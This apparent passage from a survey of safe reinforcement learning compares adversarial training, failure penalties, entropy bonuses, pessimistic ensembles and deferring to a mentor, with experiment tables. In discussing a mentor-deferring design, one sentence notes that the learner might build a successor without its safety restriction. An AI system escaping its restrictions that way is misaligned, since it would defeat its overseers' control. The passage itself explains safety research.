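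On the cliff edge, the adversary always steps south, so the learner leaves the edge when α exceeds 0.2%. Uniform random moves have to be four times as frequent to have the same effect, because only one of the four actions is a step south. With a hundred actions, one of them fatal, random moves would have to be a hundred times as frequent as the adversary's. This is a good reason to use an adversary on robots with many joints.

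At α = 0.001 the learner still takes the path along the edge. The criterion uses the worst-case effect of a disturbance but averages over whether one occurs, so it is much closer to movement noise than to the strict worst-case criteria.

The second criterion is for continuous actions, and its adversary interferes slightly on every step. The executed action is (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the learner's choice and ā the adversary's. If actions range from −1 to 1 and α = 0.1, a learner that chooses 0.5 ends up executing an action between 0.35 and 0.55. Tessler and colleagues compare the first criterion to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as extra weight. Under the second criterion, the best policy may have to be random, because the adversary can exploit a predictable action.

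Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots with a version of DDPG that included an adversary. They tuned the settings on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and reused them on the other robots. They then tested the policies with random actions mixed in and with body masses not used in training. On most of the robots, policies trained under either criterion did better than ordinary DDPG, even without these disturbances.

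That last result suggests that some of the gain did not come from caution. The first criterion also beat the baseline when the learner had no exploration noise of its own, so the adversary evidently provided useful exploration. When the adversary was used only in the updates and not in data collection, the second criterion kept most of its advantage but the first did not. The first criterion also did worse than ordinary training on a pole-balancing task. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings from Hopper may not have suited this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the learner to balance the pole at all.

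Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, avoid training a separate adversary. Their update values the next state as if the most harmful perturbation up to a fixed size would hit the next action:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · min over δ of Q(s′, a′ + δ)

Here a′ is the policy's next action and δ is the perturbation. The learner also keeps an ordinary estimate of the return and uses a weight to balance the two when it updates its policy.

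They compared this with TD3, a successor to DDPG, with and without random action noise in training, and with the better of Tessler and colleagues' two criteria. The table gives average returns without any attack, then returns under the strongest attack they tried.

| Robot | Plain TD3 | Random noise | Tessler and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
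| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

Training with the older criteria lost most of the normal return on two of the four robots, which contradicts the 2019 results. Nie and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, so the settings may have favoured their own method, but results this low suggest that training against an adversary is fragile. Under attack, random noise clearly helped on Ant but did not help on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, the results of the three methods that prepare for disturbances differ by less than their standard errors under the strongest attack.

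Chen and colleagues ran a broader comparison, which left out Tessler and colleagues' criteria, and also found mixed results. They tested 14 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones under 220 kinds of disturbance, scaling scores so that two reference returns count as 0 and 100. The robust group scored 10.3 points higher under the mildest disturbances but only 5.1 higher under the strongest. Methods did not reliably do best under the disturbances they were designed for.

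One of their results shows why return is a poor measure of caution. Two policies for opening a drawer with a robot arm performed equally well, at 99.6%. One stayed within its limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes, while the other, trained on varied physics without that limit, exceeded it in every episode.

### When a penalty can replace a constraint

A designer who wants the learner never to enter a hazard state can forbid it with a constraint or try to get the same result with a large enough penalty L. Without slips, a finite penalty is enough. In the noise-free corridor, for example, if a fall ends the run, any L above 9c makes jumping off worse than walking and so gives the same policy as forbidding falls.

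A penalty and a cap behave differently when the learner can slip. At p = 0.001, a 0.5% cap selects a policy that splits evenly between the edge and the detour. With a penalty, that policy is optimal only if L is exactly 200, where the learner switches from the edge to the detour and every mixture of the two is equally good. A designer who starts from an acceptable failure rate also has to find the right L by trial, and it changes whenever p does.

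A penalty has the advantage of always giving an answer. On the narrow bridge with the default noise, even turning back carries a 20% chance of falling, so no policy can meet a cap of 0.5%, but a learner with a penalty still picks the less dangerous direction.

### Entropy bonuses with failure penalties

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that a failure penalty can produce a margin without any noise in the training environment if the learner also gets an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how random the policy is in a state:

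H(s) = − Σ π(a | s) · ln π(a | s)

It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and ln 4, about 1.39, if it picks among four actions equally often. The learner maximises the average of

Σ γᵗ · ( rₜ + τ · H(sₜ) − L · [step t enters a hazard state] )

where τ (tau), the temperature, sets how much randomness is worth. Designers normally use the bonus to encourage exploration during training. Massiani and colleagues instead studied its effect on the policy that training ends with.

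Beside a cliff, one of the four actions is fatal. A policy that never takes it can have an entropy of at most ln 3, about 1.10, so each step there loses up to 0.29τ of bonus. A cell one row farther from the edge loses some bonus too, because moving down into the edge row has become less attractive. The effect spreads outward and weakens with distance. The learner ends up preferring cells where many actions are safe and lead to other such cells.

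This mechanism differs from slips, which happen at the same rate however much is at stake. This learner can act as precisely as it likes in any state, but it gives up some bonus when it does. G-learning avoids the cliff for much the same reason.

The learned policy is random, and no finite penalty reduces its probability of taking unsafe actions to zero. Massiani and colleagues therefore keep only the policy's mode, the most probable action in each state. They prove that above some finite penalty, the mode is the same as it would be if the unsafe actions were forbidden, and that following it never leads to a hazard state. The proof assumes a world without slips, and their evidence that the mode also tolerates noise comes from experiments.

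The first experiment is a small cliff walk with three cliff cells in the middle of the bottom row and a target column on the right. Every step outside those cells costs 1. As the temperature rises, the mode's path moves farther from the cliff and takes longer to reach the target. When the step cost is removed and only entropy counts, a learner starting on the left heads for the top left corner and never crosses to the target.

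With a fixed penalty, raising the temperature τ eventually makes the learner less safe. Suppose the total value of stepping off the cliff is 10 lower than that of going east. The policy then steps off exp(−10/τ) times as often as it goes east, which is about once for every 22,000 steps east at τ = 1 and once for every seven at τ = 5. To keep this ratio constant, the gap in value has to grow in proportion to τ. In the cliff experiment, the smallest penalty that kept even the policy's mode safe rose with the temperature.

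The second experiment uses a pendulum that starts upright. The learner earns the most reward when the pendulum leans 40°, and an angle beyond 90° counts as a failure, with a penalty of 90. The motor is too weak to hold the pendulum at 40°, so the learner has to stop short of that. At low temperatures, it lets the pendulum lean almost as far as the motor can hold. At higher temperatures, it keeps the pendulum closer to upright, where it can recover from more mistakes.

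The third experiment uses Hopper, with a penalty for losing its upright posture. The paper gives both 300 and 500 as the size of this penalty. Massiani and colleagues trained both robots without external noise, using soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus. They then added a random error of up to a fixed size to every action and counted how often the mode avoided failure. Commands range from −2 to 2 for the pendulum and from −1 to 1 for Hopper. The table averages 25 training runs per temperature.

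| Temperature | Pendulum, errors up to 1.0 | Pendulum, errors up to 1.6 | Hopper, no errors | Hopper, errors up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

The pendulum results are striking because the learner encountered none of these errors in training. Hopper's results vary much more between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points in the last column. At the highest temperature, Hopper sometimes failed even without errors.

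Both robots earned less as the temperature rose. Hopper's gait became slower, and in some runs it learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. Massiani and colleagues describe standing still as arguably Hopper's most robust behaviour. A standing robot counts as a success in the table, so the figures overstate how well Hopper hops under disturbance.

The corridor has a similar limit, at a temperature of about 0.8 when c = 1 and there is no discounting. Above that temperature, the bonus for wandering exceeds the step cost, so the learner has no incentive to finish.

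Programmers often lower the temperature towards the end of training. Massiani and colleagues advise against this if robustness matters, because the margin shrinks with the temperature.

### Care in unfamiliar situations

So far the designer has always marked the hazard states. A person driving in snow for the first time slows down without ever having skidded. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) tried to get this kind of behaviour from a learner.

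Their learner trains many neural networks to predict rewards from the same examples, each from a different random start. The networks' predictions are similar in situations like those examples but may differ in new ones. The learner repeatedly draws N of these networks and improves its policy for the k that predict the worst returns. It plans for the average prediction when k = N, and for the most pessimistic of 20 when k = 1 and N = 20. This is close to CVaR, except that the bad tail consists of possible reward functions instead of unlucky runs.

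Suppose an unfamiliar dark patch lies across the learner's path, and going around it means a loss of 2. Of the learner's 20 networks, 19 predict no loss from crossing and one predicts a loss of 20. The average predicted loss from crossing is 1, so a learner that plans for the average crosses, while one that plans for the worst of the 20 predictions goes around.

In the first test, the learner saw a handwritten digit and earned 1 for naming it correctly and nothing for a mistake. An eleventh action, which amounted to asking for help, always earned 0.25. After training, Mohammedalamen and colleagues showed it pictures of clothing and letters. A learner that relied on a single network asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing pictures. The 1-of-20 learner asked on 89% of them and on 68% of the letters, but on only 2% of new digits. The letters it didn't ask about, such as *o* and *s*, tended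 to look like digits.

Those figures come from planning for one picture at a time. When the learner planned for all the pictures together, it asked for help on only 29% of the clothing and 6% of the letters. A network that predicts a poor result for one picture may predict a good one for another, so the worst predictions partly cancel out.

Another version penalized asking for help when a signal in the picture showed that help was unavailable. The cautious learners asked only when help was available. Otherwise they chose answers that lost little if wrong, though nobody had told them which answers those were.

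The last test was a small driving game. The car earned a reward of 1 for each space it moved forward and lost twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When they appeared on the road, the learners that planned for the average kept driving at nearly full speed. The more cautious ones drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Some of the networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, which was enough for the cautious learners to treat speed as risky.

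Slips in familiar states can't teach a learner to be cautious about unfamiliar things. They show it how often its moves go astray among states whose rewards it knows, but not what a new kind of object does. A learner trained with slips beside a cliff keeps a row away from the edge, but its estimate for the dark patch is still an extrapolation, and it acts on that estimate as confidently as before. The rewards in the digit test involved no chance, so a learner that guarded only against bad luck would have behaved like an ordinary one.

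Slips can push the learner into more states during training, but they don't change how it treats states that are still new to it.

The method fails if all the networks wrongly predict that the patch is harmless, because the learner then crosses it. With only 1% of the digits for training, planning for the worst predictions didn't make the learner ask for help more often, because the networks had not yet learned that asking for help always brings a reward. The experiments also assumed that the learner could predict how its actions would move it, even in the new situations, and each experiment needed 2,000 networks.

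Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) applied the idea to learners that can't always see their reward in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*. Their example is a robot that waters plants and gets feedback only when someone is watching. A network that predicts the missing rewards usually helps, but it can extrapolate wrongly and lead to harmful behaviour. They report that planning for pessimistic predictions made the robot more careful where it had no feedback.

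*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) analyses a more theoretical design, in which the danger exists only in the learner's prior beliefs. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the learner's model allows for a reward of −L. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose. Whenever its predicted value drops to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

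If q is the probability that an unfamiliar step leads to a reward of −L forever, the value of taking it is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L = 199, a 1% chance is enough to make the learner call the mentor. The learner is still risk-neutral, so its caution comes entirely from a penalty that never occurs in the real world.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the learner eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, while calling on mentors less and less often. They also prove that the learner never causes a given kind of event before a mentor does, if L is large enough for that event. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event.

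The proofs concern an idealised learner that no computer can run, and there are no experiments yet. The restriction rules out good novelties as well as bad ones, so the learner can't achieve anything simple to describe that its mentors never would. The learner might also build a successor without the restriction.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also relies on a mentor. It proves a guarantee of high reward in worlds where some mistakes can never be undone, so the learner must be effective as well as avoid catastrophe. The guarantee depends on the learner having a way to measure how similar two states are.

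### What each method needs and what it gives up

All the methods that rely on marked hazards fail in the same way if the designer misses a hazard. The methods for unfamiliar situations don't need hazards to be marked, but most of them need something safe to fall back on, such as a help action or a mentor.

| Method | What the designer must supply | What the learner may give up |
|---|---|---|
| Movement noise | Hazard states, L, and the direction and rate of slips | Two steps per run in a corridor with no real slips |
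| Risk aversion | L and a degree of risk aversion | Good gambles that involve no hazard |
| Cap on failures | Hazard states and an acceptable failure rate | Any solution at all, if every policy breaks the cap |
| Worst-case planning | The set of possible worlds | A lot of return if the set is too wide |
| Occasional adversary | Only α, besides the rewards | Between nothing and most of the normal return |
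| Entropy bonus with penalty | Hazard states, τ, and an L that grows with τ | Speed, and sometimes the task itself |
| Planning for pessimistic networks | Varied training data and a network design that leads to useful disagreement | Reward on new situations that were harmless |
| Deferring to a mentor | A mentor who is safe in every situation | Achievements beyond the mentor's |

The choice depends mostly on which of these the designer can supply with confidence. A designer who has measured how often a robot slips can use that rate, and needs a stricter criterion only if the average loss is the wrong thing to minimise. One who knows that the motors are unreliable but not how they fail will find it easier to choose α than to specify a full set of possible worlds. If the robot will meet objects nobody has thought of, better estimates of its slips won't help, and a reliable way of asking for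 help is likely to do more good.
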